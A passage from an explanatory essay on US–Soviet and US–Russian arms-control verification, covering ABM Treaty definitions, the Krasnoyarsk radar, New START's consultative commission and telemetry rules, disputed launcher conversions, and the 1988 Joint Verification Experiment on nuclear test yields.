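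The 1985 rule applied only when missiles were in flight. Reagan's 1988 instructions identified two activities it did not cover: running ABM radars during the launch of air-defence missiles, and running ABM and air-defence radars together when nothing was in the air.

The US government also continued to use its own definition. In February 1990 the Bush administration reported that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the ban on testing in an ABM mode. In the same report, it acknowledged that it knew of no violations under the 1978 definition. It based the charge on the unilateral US statement of 1972, which the Soviets had never accepted. The experts had written a workable joint standard but could not make the US government use it to judge Soviet compliance.

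### Speed and range limits in 1997

The treaty also did not define a strategic ballistic missile. In 1972 the two governments had in mind the missiles that the Interim Agreement covered. These included the Soviet SS-N-5, a submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s both countries had retired their older, shorter-range submarine missiles, while China had the CSS-2, a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. As the Congressional Research Service explains, if the threshold were 1,400 kilometres, the ABM Treaty could apply to advanced American defences against regional missiles.

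The Clinton administration wanted to build such defences and proposed a simple dividing line. An interceptor would count as an ABM interceptor only if it had shown that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres a second. Russia feared that the United States might use the new systems against its strategic missiles, so it wanted to limit the defences themselves.

A speed limit works as a dividing line because a ballistic missile needs more speed to fly further. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation, the lowest speed v that carries a missile over a given distance is:

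v² = gr × 2 sin(θ/2) / (1 + sin(θ/2))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, r is the Earth's radius, and θ is the distance divided by r, in radians. The formula gives about 3.5 kilometres a second for a flight of 1,400 kilometres, 5.2 for 3,500 kilometres and 7.2 for 10,000. A limit of 5 kilometres a second therefore separates regional missiles like the CSS-2 from the intercontinental missiles that the treaty was mainly about.

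The final texts treated slow and fast interceptors differently. A system with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres a second complied with the treaty if its owner never tested it against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. The same target limits applied to faster interceptors, and the parties also agreed not to base these in space. But each government would decide for itself whether a faster system that met these conditions complied with the treaty.

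The texts thus left open the question that worried Russia most. The parties tried to make up for this by exchanging information about their plans each year. Critics in Congress expected the United States to hold back its programmes to avoid long arguments with Russia about compliance.

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had to break the deadlock over fast interceptors. At Helsinki in March 1997, they agreed on the main terms, including the ban on space-based interceptors. Their statement in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997) referred later concerns about such systems to the SCC. According to its statement in Disarmament Diplomacy, the commission finished the detailed texts on 21 August. The US and Russian commissioners, Stanley Riveles and Viktor Koltunov, signed them in September with representatives of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Clinton had still not sent the agreements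 to the Senate in April 2000, and they never entered into force.

### Exact numbers or general words?

Graybeal thought a treaty's text could be too precise. He told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in 1979 that a numerical definition of "ABM mode" could have invited the other side "to design around the limitations". If a treaty bans tests above a certain speed, engineers can learn a lot by testing just below it, and their government can truthfully say it has complied. General wording lets the other government challenge any activity that looks wrong. Graybeal approved of the vague ban on "deliberate concealment measures" for the same reason. An exact definition would have required the Americans to tell the Soviets which missile test signals they needed to receive.

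The SA-5 case partly supports him. The United States could challenge the radar's use without proving that it had crossed a numerical limit, and the activity stopped. But the general wording only postponed the work of definition, which then took the two governments years.

Graybeal's testimony also contains much of the opposing case. He said that clear, mutually agreed definitions were essential, that the Soviets cared about the letter of an agreement, and that unilateral statements did not bind them. The Americans had learned this from the SS-19 missile. The Interim Agreement restricted heavy missiles, but the two sides never agreed on how large a missile had to be to count as heavy. The United States announced its own definition, and some members of Congress believed this settled the matter. The Soviets then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced. Graybeal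 recalled being told in Congress that even if the deployment was not technically a violation, it violated the agreement "as presented to Congress". A Heritage Foundation paper, *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, went further, arguing that key terms had remained undefined because this suited Soviet weapons plans.

Each government's preference seems to have depended on whether it expected to challenge a programme or defend one. In the 1970s the Americans were questioning Soviet radars and valued general wording. In the 1990s they wanted to build new defences and asked for a number that would protect their programme from Russian objections. In 1988 the Soviets proposed sorting radars by their measurable characteristics. The Americans refused, arguing that such comparisons gave ambiguous results and that a radar's role depended on the systems around it. The objection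 had some merit, since a radar that cannot guide an interceptor can still pass warnings to one that can.

The Pentagon had meanwhile combined numerical limits with a general rule. In 1972 its research director, John Foster, told senators that tests of non-ABM systems should stay below a target speed of 2 kilometres a second and an interception height of 40 kilometres. Officials called these limits the "Foster Box". According to the Congressional Research Service, crossing them did not count as a violation but required officials to review the test under the 1978 definition. A government gains less by designing around such limits, because staying within them does not prove compliance. But this was an internal American practice, and a joint version would need both sides to report their tests honestly or detect each other's tests reliably.

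### A large radar in the wrong place

In mid-1983, American intelligence found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. Such radars take years to build, so the ABM Treaty's negotiators had considered them the slowest part of a nationwide missile defence to complete. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory.

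The United States raised the issue of the radar in the SCC that autumn. The Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty did not restrict where space-tracking radars could be built. This was a weakness in the rules. A large phased-array radar can watch for missiles or track satellites, so its legality could depend on what its owner said it was for.

American experts tested the Soviet explanation against the building. A phased-array radar works best straight ahead. If operators steer the beam 60 degrees away, the antenna presents only half its area in that direction, because cos 60° is 0.5. The tilt of the antenna face therefore shows what its designers wanted to watch. The tilt at Krasnoyarsk suited long-range surveillance of the horizon. The Soviets suggested that the beam's electrical axis would point higher than the face, but the Americans answered that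 this did not change what the structure was best suited to do.

The coverage was also wrong for the stated purpose. According to the instructions in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the radar could not follow spacecraft from Soviet launch sites as they entered orbit or landed, or track the first orbit of satellites launched from Vandenberg, California. It could occasionally see some higher satellites, but other Soviet radars were better at that. But it filled a large gap in the Soviet early-warning network and resembled other radars that the Soviets themselves had described as early-warning radars.

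The technical case was strong, but the dispute lasted six years because the Soviet Union tied it to other disagreements. Several Soviet offers depended on the United States giving up its early-warning radars at Thule and Fylingdales, or accepting the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, under which testing space-based defences was banned. The Reagan administration had announced in 1985 that the treaty did not ban such tests.

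| Date | Soviet step | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Offers to stop construction | US gives up the radars at Thule, Greenland, and Fylingdales, England |
| September 1987 | Lets a US congressional team inspect the site | None |
| October 1987 | Stops construction | None |
| July 1988 | Offers to dismantle the equipment but keep the building | US accepts the traditional reading |
| May 1989 | Reportedly offers to dismantle everything | US accepts the traditional reading |
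| September 1989 | Agrees to dismantle everything | None |

Graybeal had warned in 1979 against tying one compliance issue to another. Here the Soviets tied the radar to the future of American missile defence, which no commissioner had the authority to bargain over.

Washington gave its own experts little to do. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the SCC between 1981 and 1985. For the 1988 treaty review, the President instructed the delegation to avoid technical discussions and not to negotiate on the outstanding issues. The American objective was to have both radar buildings demolished and their foundations destroyed with explosives. The delegation was also to argue that the review made the SCC's second session that year unnecessary.

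At the review the Soviets raised their own question about a new radar installation at Vardø in Norway. A White House message in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Editorial Note* says the State Department told the delegation to leave this out of its reports because it was sensitive. The 1977 and 1982 reviews had produced joint communiqués. In 1988 the two governments issued separate statements a day apart, according to the chronology in FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts*.

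The congressional visitors of 1987 had already found good evidence that the radar was meant for early warning. The unfinished buildings had fragile windows, relied on outside power and had no protection against nuclear blast. The radar's reported frequency, about 150 megahertz, was less than a tenth of what modern ABM radars use. That frequency suited early warning, but it would have made tracking less accurate and allowed nuclear explosions to blind the radar easily. The Soviets probably chose the inland site to save money, because a lawful network would have needed one or two radars in remote north-eastern Siberia.

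The foreign ministers ended the dispute. Eduard Shevardnadze told James Baker in September 1989 that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later, he told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty.

### What the experts could settle

The radar's location and orientation were the same in 1989 as in 1983, but the Soviet leadership had become willing to admit a violation and pay for the remedy. More technical work in the SCC could hardly have produced that decision, although a better-supported commission might have narrowed the argument sooner.

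The experts did better with an undefined phrase than with a fairly clear rule because they could write a definition for the phrase. Neither government had to confess to anything, and the Soviets could comply by switching off a radar during certain tests. At Krasnoyarsk the main rule already existed. The Soviets had to choose between keeping an expensive radar and keeping the treaty, and advisers could not make that choice for them. The 1997 texts fall between these cases, because the presidents settled what the experts could not and the commission then turned the presidents' terms into detailed rules.

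A smaller dispute shows that governments can sometimes remove a problem without agreeing on the term behind it. In 1987 the Soviets dismantled two ABM radars at Sary Shagan and moved parts of them to an electronics plant at Gomel, in Belarus. The United States argued that the radars were types tested in an ABM mode, so paragraph 8 of the 1978 statement barred the Soviets from deploying them there for any purpose. The Soviets replied that disassembled parts were not a deployment, a word the treaty did not define. They let American officials inspect the parts in December 1987. A year later they agreed on procedures for destroying the parts, and they destroyed them that winter. The two governments still disagreed about whether the Soviets had broken the treaty.

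## What did technical experts settle under New START?

New START limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Its detailed Protocol and three annexes left the BCC with fewer gaps to fill than the SCC had faced in 1972. The treaty also let inspectors onto the other side's bases. In its first eleven months, the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications and carried out 33 inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The BCC's experts mostly dealt with practical problems in these exchanges and inspections, such as how to play the other side's missile recordings or where to put a sign on a submarine.

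### What the commission could decide

The BCC had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. Either side could call a session and put questions on the agenda. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the Obama administration prepared for the Senate, the negotiators modelled the BCC closely on the START I commission. Under that commission's rules, each side could send a commissioner, a deputy, members, advisers and experts. The BCC's commissioners in the early years were John Ordway, an American ambassador, and Vladimir Leontyev of Russia, and their names appear on its first telemetry decision (Bilateral Consultative Commission, 2012).

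The Protocol let the two sides use the BCC to:

- resolve questions about compliance;
- agree on further measures to make the treaty more effective;
- discuss what distinguishes missile-defence interceptors and their launchers from offensive ones;
- resolve whether the treaty applied to a new kind of strategic weapon;
- discuss anything else that either side raised.

The two countries could also use the BCC to make technical changes to the Protocol without formally amending the treaty. They had to agree in the BCC before either published data about the other's forces, apart from overall totals.

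"Resolve" is a stronger verb than the ABM Treaty's "consider", but the BCC could still act only if both sides agreed. The rule on new weapons shows how little the stronger wording achieved. During the negotiations, the Americans said they would not count future non-nuclear weapons of strategic range that fell outside the treaty's definitions. If Russia objected to such a weapon, the United States would have to try to resolve the question in the BCC, but it could deploy the weapon in the meantime. But Russia's ratification law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), called for the two sides to agree in the BCC on how to count such weapons before either deployed them. They had not settled this disagreement when the treaty entered into force.

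### Where the experts appear in the record

The commissioners signed eight numbered agreements between 2012 and 2017.

| Agreement | Signed | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2012 | How to demonstrate telemetry recordings and playback equipment |
| 2 | February 2012 | Which part of a missile's flight the recordings cover |
| 3 | September 2012 | Which playback equipment each side could buy |
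| 4 | September 2012 | How inspectors may seal the containers that hold their radiation detectors |
| 5 | February 2014 | How to check the position of a cover on a Trident II missile |
| 6 | October 2015 | A later deadline for the yearly telemetry discussion |
| 7 | April 2017 | A new list of American radiation detectors, and control of access to detectors |
| 8 | October 2017 | Special dates for the data updates of 2018 |

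None of the eight texts mentions a working group. Experts from the two sides may well have met in such groups, since the START I commission could form them and the BCC's rules were very similar. That is an inference, and the public record does not show who drafted any of the texts.

There is better evidence that experts met to look at equipment. The treaty required each side to demonstrate its telemetry recordings and playback machines to the other within 180 days of entry into force, by early August 2011. The opening lines of the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) confirm that both sides had done so. The treaty also provided for training courses and for weapons exhibitions, where one side's specialists could look at the other's hardware.

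BCC sessions were much shorter than those of the SCC, whose experts had once spent eleven weeks in Geneva on a single text. The first two lasted 12 and 15 days, so much of the technical preparation must have taken place in the two capitals. Experience also made the work faster, because both negotiating teams had included former START I inspectors, who knew which rules had caused trouble at bases.

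Agreement 5 shows how detailed these agreements could be. When Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a Trident II, an American submarine missile, they viewed its front section under a cover. They needed to know that the cover was in the same position as in an American demonstration at Kings Bay, Georgia, in February 2005, since a cover in a different position might hide something. Under the agreement, the Americans fitted a measuring device while the last group of inspectors watched, and took two measurements from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor. The inspectors read and averaged the results. The average had to be within 3 centimetres of a benchmark, which was 23 centimetres for one type of cover and 24 for the other.

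The commissioners signed this agreement nine years after the demonstration. New START's experts were thus able to use what their predecessors had demonstrated under START I. The delay is not evidence that the experts were slow, because START I expired and New START replaced it during those years.

In Agreement 8, the commissioners ended a regular six-month data period early so that each side would report its forces as they stood on 5 February 2018, when the treaty's limits took effect. The period would otherwise have run to the end of that month.

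### What a missile test reveals

Half of the eight agreements concern telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Analysts can use these measurements to work out how much the missile weighs at launch, how long its engines burn and how often it manoeuvres to release warheads. They can also estimate its throw-weight, roughly the weight of the payload it can carry.

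The last of these follows from simple physics. Above the atmosphere, an accelerometer on the missile measures the engine's thrust F divided by the missile's remaining mass m:

a = F / m

If the engine produces 200,000 newtons and the accelerometer reads 40 metres per second squared, the remaining mass is 5,000 kilograms. An analyst who knows the last stage weighs 1,500 kilograms at that moment can subtract to get a payload of 3,500 kilograms. As the stage burns fuel, its mass falls and the reading rises, so an analyst with a full recording can make many such estimates.

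START I limited throw-weight. It also assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, based partly on its flight tests. Both rules depended on test data, so the treaty required each side to broadcast its measurements (telemetry) openly on nearly every test flight and hand over tapes afterwards. New START did not limit throw-weight, and it counted the warheads actually on each missile. Robert Gates, the US Secretary of Defense, therefore said that the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify New START.

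The American negotiators still wanted some telemetry, partly because US intelligence agencies had found it useful under START I. Russia resisted because it was developing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones, so Russia would have revealed more than it learned. According to press reports, the two sides began to settle the dispute in January 2010, when the US National Security Adviser and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff visited Moscow. The Americans gave up a general ban on encryption, and the Russians agreed to share data from a few launches a year.

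### One launch each, every year

Before each test launch, a government had to decide whether it might later want to share the data. If so, it had to announce the radio frequencies and how the signal would carry the data, and it could not encrypt or jam the signal. It could conceal any data from other launches. Data from the warheads' re-entry vehicles were exempt from these rules in every case.

Early the next year, the two sides met in the BCC and agreed on how many launches each would share, which had to be the same number for both and no more than five. Each side then chose which of its own launches to share and had 60 days from the BCC's decision to hand over the recordings and the documents needed to interpret them.

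The Bilateral Consultative Commission issued a *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* for each year from 2012 to 2019, and every decision gives the number as one launch by each side. The first four decisions date from February. Agreement 6 then extended the period for this discussion from the first 65 days of the year to the first 120, and the next four decisions came in April.

Under Agreement 2, each recording began when the first-stage motor ignited and normally ended with the command that separated the last stage from the dispensing mechanism, the device that aims and releases the warheads. If the missile went out of control before that command, the recording ended one second after control was lost, or earlier if the signal failed. These end points limited what the receiving side could learn, because on a missile with a dispensing mechanism the recording stopped before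 the first warhead was released.

### Why one side must be able to read the other's recordings

A telemetry recording is a long string of ones and zeros. The sixteen bits 0000001111101000, for example, represent 1,000 if read as one number, or 3 and 232 if read as two eight-bit numbers. If the format allows negative values, the 232 may instead be −24. An analyst can't tell which reading is right without knowing the format.

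A missile's telemetry groups bits into words and words into frames, with a fixed pattern of bits marking where each frame begins or ends. The treaty therefore required the side providing a recording to supply what the negotiators called interpretive data. These gave the number of bits per word, words per frame and frames per second, along with the position of every measurement and any method of compression or error correction. Each measurement needed a label, but the label did not have to identify what was being measured, so an analyst who had extracted a series of numbers might still have to work out whether it showed a temperature or a fuel pressure.

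A government could also have followed the treaty's wording while revealing nothing, by recording its data on a medium that only its own laboratories could play. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the rules on recording techniques were meant to prevent this.

Agreement 1 set out what had to happen when a side demonstrated new recordings or equipment after the first round of 2011. The host had to:

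1. explain how it turned the radio signal into a recording, or provide data for converting the recording back to the form it had on board the missile;
2. show every type of recording medium it planned to use, containing either real telemetry or a realistic imitation;
3. play each type on its own equipment, with a display or indicator to show that the machine was working properly;
4. answer the visitors' questions about how they could play the recordings themselves;
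5. provide sample summaries and sample interpretive data.

The visitors then took the sample recordings home. This was probably the most useful step, because they could test their own machines on data whose contents they already knew. If the machines failed, the visitors could raise the problem in the BCC before they had to play a real recording.

They could also buy the host's machine. Agreement 3 lists the equipment. Russia offered a playback device called the RS120/E5, made by a research centre of a technical university in St Petersburg. The United States offered a DRS8200X from Wideband Systems, a Maryland company, with a keyboard, a mouse and two cables. The seller had 30 days after a request to quote a price and a delivery time, and normally had 120 days to deliver once the buyer accepted. The treaty also gave buyers the right to spare parts and training.

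Governments had to announce their radio frequencies before a launch because the other side could not tell whether a recording was genuine just by reading it. That side could pick up the broadcast with its own antennas and compare it with the recording that arrived months later. Anyone who altered the recording risked a mismatch with the signal the other side had already stored.

### Was a single launch worth exchanging?

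In February 2012 The Daily Signal, an outlet of the Heritage Foundation, called the commission's first decision another concession to Russian demands. It argued that sharing data from one launch a year would set a bad precedent, and that Moscow would probably hand over data from ageing missiles and keep data from its new ones secret. Because Russia could encrypt all its other tests, the outlet expected American knowledge of the new missiles to decline. It also worried about a "breakout", in which Russia would quickly load more warheads onto missiles able to carry them.

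The prediction about the precedent was correct. Over eight years, each side shared data from eight launches, although the treaty allowed forty. The critics were also right that the rules let a government choose its least revealing test, even a test of an old type of missile whose telemetry the other side had already received under START I.

Their case was weaker where they treated the telemetry exchange as part of verification. Each side checked the warhead limit through declarations and inspections. According to the *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, which covers 2024, inspectors could confirm the actual number of warheads on up to ten missiles a year. More telemetry would not have improved that count. Even the breakout argument only partly applied, because the recordings stopped before the missile released its warheads. Analysts could still estimate the payload's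 weight, and from that the maximum number of warheads the missile could lift.

The exchange was probably worth little as intelligence. It had more value as a working arrangement, because both sides kept compatible machines and formats that each knew the other could read, so a single decision in the BCC could have raised the number of launches covered from one to five. But no technical obstacle had kept the number at one, and the experts' work could not make either government want to share more.

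### A sign beside the hatch

Every missile under the treaty had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. Inspectors visiting a submarine base chose one missile and counted its warheads, so they had to be sure they were looking at the right one. Because a missile's number is hard to read when it is inside a submarine's launch tube, an annex to the Protocol required the host to replicate the number "directly on" the launcher.

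The launcher is part of the submarine, so a literal reading of the numbering requirement would have made crews attach numbers to the vessel itself. The two delegations discussed the problem at their sixth session. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements* (2013) records the result, dated 21 November. The host could put the number on a sign mounted on a stand or traffic-style cone next to the hatch. If the host built a temporary shelter over the tube for the inspection, the number also had to be visible inside the shelter.

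A sign next to a tube is plainly different from a number directly on it. Both sides could accept the change because the sign still connected a number with a tube, which was the rule's purpose, and neither side had to give up any information. They left the annex as it was and recorded a "mutual understanding" of what would satisfy it.

The START I commission had used the same kind of statement. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statements* (1996), from the end of its fourteenth session, include one on handling telemetry tapes that were incomplete or too poor to process. The receiving government would send a standard notification through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (the two countries' permanent message link) or an equivalent channel. The answer would come through diplomatic channels, which would also carry questions about interpretive data in both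 directions.

Unlike the 2013 statement, which loosened a rule, the 1996 statement confirmed an existing practice. In the 1996 statement, the parties also agreed to answer questions about interpretive data as quickly as possible, but they put off setting deadlines until they had more experience. New START's negotiators later set deadlines of 180 days for one government to object to interpretive data and 60 days for the other to reply. The START I commission had in effect tested a procedure that negotiators could write into the next treaty.

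It also handled smaller matters. START I had set the price of a telemetry tape at zero, but governments had apparently been billing each other anyway. In another statement that day, the parties let the paid bills stand and reduced all unpaid and future ones to zero. A third statement dealt with old missiles and other weapons on public display. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation lists similar results from other sessions, including a provision for diplomats to meet inspectors at their point of entry. These details are worth settling because inspections happen every few weeks, and an unsettled one causes the same argument each time.

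### Ninety-seven conversions

The BCC had much less success with a dispute over how the United States met the treaty's limits. The Navy sealed four missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, and the Air Force modified 41 B-52H bombers so they could not deliver nuclear weapons, according to The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt After Accusing U.S*. The United States stopped counting these 56 tubes and 41 bombers. On 5 February 2018, when the limits took effect, it had 800 launchers and bombers by its own count. If the conversions did not qualify, it had 897. Russia also objected to how the United States had stopped counting four silos used for training. Including those silos would have brought the total to 901.

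Russia objected that the changes looked reversible. To convert a tube, the Navy removed the gas generators that push the missile out and bolted the hatch shut, and a shipyard could presumably reverse both steps. The bombers were harder to judge, because a nuclear B-52H and a conventional one differ mainly in equipment inside the aircraft, and the absence of equipment is difficult to prove. Russia said it could not confirm that either kind of conversion had worked. *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019) describes an unsigned letter to American lawmakers in which Russian officials said they had been unable to corroborate the conversion of the Trident launchers since 2015 and warned that the problem could hurt talks on extending the treaty.

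The United States replied that the treaty did not require a conversion to be permanent. The Protocol listed several methods for converting a submarine tube and let the owner use any of them. One was to make the tube too short or narrow for a missile, which would have been hard to undo. Another, which the Navy had chosen, was to remove equipment needed for a launch. While the treaty lasted, Russia could also send inspectors to check that the tubes were still disabled.

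The treaty also required each side to hold a demonstration of the first item of each type it converted, and the other side could use what it saw as the basis for confirming later conversions. If a conversion method was ambiguous or did not achieve its purpose, the converting side had to hold another demonstration. The Protocol gave each side the right to confirm the other's conversions, but it did not specify how much evidence was enough or what should happen if the visitors left unconvinced.

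The Americans seem to have had the better case on the wording of the Protocol, since they used a method it allowed. The Russians had a reasonable point about its purpose, because a launcher that its owner can restore fairly easily resembles an empty one, which the treaty counted towards the limit of 800. An inspector could see that a tube was out of action on the day of the inspection, but not how quickly a shipyard could restore it.

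New START's negotiators wanted cheaper and more flexible conversion rules than START I's, and Russia itself had complained about the cost of the old ones. The Congressional Research Service calls the new rules far less demanding. Both governments saved money, but the BCC's experts later had no common standard to apply. Under the SCC's 1974 test, which compared the time needed to restore a launcher with the time needed to build one, they could have measured how many weeks a shipyard needs to refit a launch tube.

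Politics then made a compromise less likely. The two sides reportedly considered a joint statement that only recorded their disagreement, but they did not issue one. By 2018 a senior Russian official was saying that Moscow would discuss extending the treaty only if Washington returned to full compliance. The military stakes were modest, because the United States could have added many warheads to its deployed missiles with or without the 56 tubes. That made the issue useful for bargaining, since Russia could press or drop it at little risk.

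In February 2021 Russia dropped the condition, and the two governments extended the treaty for five years. In a statement included in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the Russian Foreign Ministry stressed that the treaty would continue without amendments or additions. The extension did not settle the dispute over the conversions. In December 2023 the Deep Cuts Commission (2023) still described the dispute as something Russia could pursue if both sides returned to full implementation.

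By then the BCC had stopped meeting. It held its nineteenth and last session in October 2021, before relations broke down over the war in Ukraine. In March 2023, after suspending the treaty, Russia rejected an American proposal for an emergency session.

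## How have rival states come to trust the same measuring equipment?

Under New START, each side recorded its own missile tests and offered the other a machine that could play the recordings. Instruments that inspectors bring to a secret site are harder to agree on, because the host fears that an instrument will collect more information than the two governments agreed to, and the inspecting state fears that the host will rig it to give a false reading.

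The obvious way to reassure one side worries the other. Letting the host examine the instrument alone gives its engineers a chance to alter it, but if the inspectors keep it sealed until it reaches the site, the host can't tell what is inside. Between 1988 and 1990, American and Soviet experts worked out a solution for monitoring nuclear tests.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, the two governments agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit applied from 31 March 1976. Neither government ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they would respect the limit.

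American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union. The magnitude m of these waves rises with the logarithm of the yield Y in kilotons. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives this relation for the main Soviet test area in Kazakhstan:

m = 4.48 + 0.79 log<sub>10</sub> Y

A 150-kiloton explosion there has a magnitude of about 6.2. In Nevada its magnitude would be roughly 0.4 lower, because hot rock deep under the American test site weakens the seismic waves. That difference corresponds to a factor of about three in yield. The Americans had met this problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for their own 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

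US analysts needed data from Soviet tests of known yield to find the right correction for Kazakhstan. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit in 1976. Its scientific panel agreed the next year that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid missing a violation. If the true correction was 0.4 and the analysts applied 0.2, a legal test of 100 kilotons would have looked like one of about 180. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

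The estimates also had a random error, which officials called a "factor of two". For a 150-kiloton explosion, 95 per cent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. This was misleading, because a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of looking like 150 or less. Lamb (1988) points out in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that the chance of two such tests both looking that small was one in 1,600. A government planning to cheat also had to consider that the error might make its test look even larger than it was.

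Analysts could reduce the random error by combining different types of seismic wave. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor F is:

F = K<sup>1/√Z</sup>

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. But some of the useful waves fade with distance, so stations inside the Soviet Union would have helped analysts.

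### A cable next to the bomb

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. A crew lowers an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. The explosion sends a shock wave through the rock, crushing the cable from the bottom up. Instruments record how quickly the cable gets shorter, and analysts use this to calculate the speed of the shock wave.

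The method is called hydrodynamic because rock under such pressure behaves like a fluid. In Lamb's simplified model, the speed u of the rock just behind the shock front depends on the yield W, the rock's density ρ and the distance R from the explosion:

u² ∝ W / (ρR³)

For a given speed, the estimated yield therefore grows with the cube of the distance. If surveyors think the cable is 11 metres from the bomb when it is 10, they will overestimate the yield by a third, or about 50 kilotons for a test at the limit. Van der Vink and Paine give the same figure for an error of one metre. Drill holes several hundred metres deep are rarely perfectly straight, so such errors were a practical concern.

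Yield estimates also depend on which data analysts use. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, one time window gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons, and a slightly narrower one gave 60. Analysts knew which window to use only from experience with similar rock.

The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. But Lamb reports that seismic methods could also reach a factor of 1.3 once analysts had calibrated the Soviet site. He adds that experts did not usually consider a third method, analysing the radioactive debris, for treaties because it could reveal the bomb's design.

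The two methods were close in accuracy, so the argument was partly about whether a complete test ban should follow. CORRTEX works only if the host announces a test and lets a crew drill beside it, so it can't detect a secret test under a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed a complete ban favoured CORRTEX for that reason. Paine was not neutral, because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was promoting seismic monitoring. But the article also quotes a former Pentagon official who had handled nuclear arms control policy, and he described the same motive among his colleagues.

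### The two explosions of 1988

At the Washington summit of December 1987, the two governments agreed to try both methods on real explosions, according to a White House statement from the Reagan Library (1988). They called this the Joint Verification Experiment. The foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow on 30 May 1988. Technicians from each country had been working at the other's test site since April.

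The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes the arrangements in Nevada. The agreement ran to 105 pages. Forty-five Soviet staff lived in the government settlement at Mercury and worked in a trailer camp, which Americans could enter only by invitation. Signs near the cables warned that guards could use deadly force. The American half of the experiment cost $25 million.

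The Americans flew about 59 tonnes of CORRTEX equipment to Kazakhstan. According to Soviet reports translated in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), a US government series, the American delegation had 46 experts.

On 28 June, the two governments exchanged yields and geological data for five past tests each, along with rock samples from their test areas. The data may have improved accuracy as much as the experiment itself did, because seismologists finally had known yields with which to correct their estimates.

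In July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed to take home. American officials called it a misunderstanding, and the three did not return to the site. The agreement included a right to search baggage, which proved useful before either explosion took place.

The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August, at a depth of 616 metres. The second was near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September, at 642 metres. Both governments had promised a yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. For each explosion, teams from both countries made hydrodynamic measurements at the site, and each country took seismic measurements from its own distant stations.

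| Explosion | Measurement | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | CORRTEX | 155–163 kilotons |
| Nevada | Soviet distant seismic stations | 140 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk | American hydrodynamic | 115 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk | Soviet hydrodynamic | 122 kilotons |

These figures come from newspapers and the Soviet news agency TASS. The official results were still classified when Sykes wrote in December 1991.

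At Semipalatinsk, the two teams' readings differed by only 6 per cent. In Nevada, the American system measured an American explosion at above the legal limit of 150 kilotons, and TASS reported this. The State Department replied that the test had conformed to the limit, and it was probably right. An instrument with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 could measure a 140-kiloton explosion as anything from 108 to 182 kilotons. But by the same reasoning, a few readings above 150 kilotons from Soviet tests had never been good evidence of cheating.

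The two explosions showed that each side could bring instruments to the other's most secret sites and get plausible readings, but they were too few to show which method was more accurate. In a September statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House said the experiments had demonstrated that CORRTEX was effective and non-intrusive, and said the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use.

### Two identical sets of equipment

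The verification protocol that the presidents signed on 1 June 1990 included both methods. Its text appears with the treaty in *Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974). For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could use the cable method to measure the shock wave at the site, record seismic waves at three stations in the host country, or do both. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site and take rock samples. If the host held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other side could still use the cable method on two of that year's largest tests and use the results to calibrate its own distant stations.

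The experts addressed the double fear of spying and rigging through a procedure for the hydrodynamic equipment:

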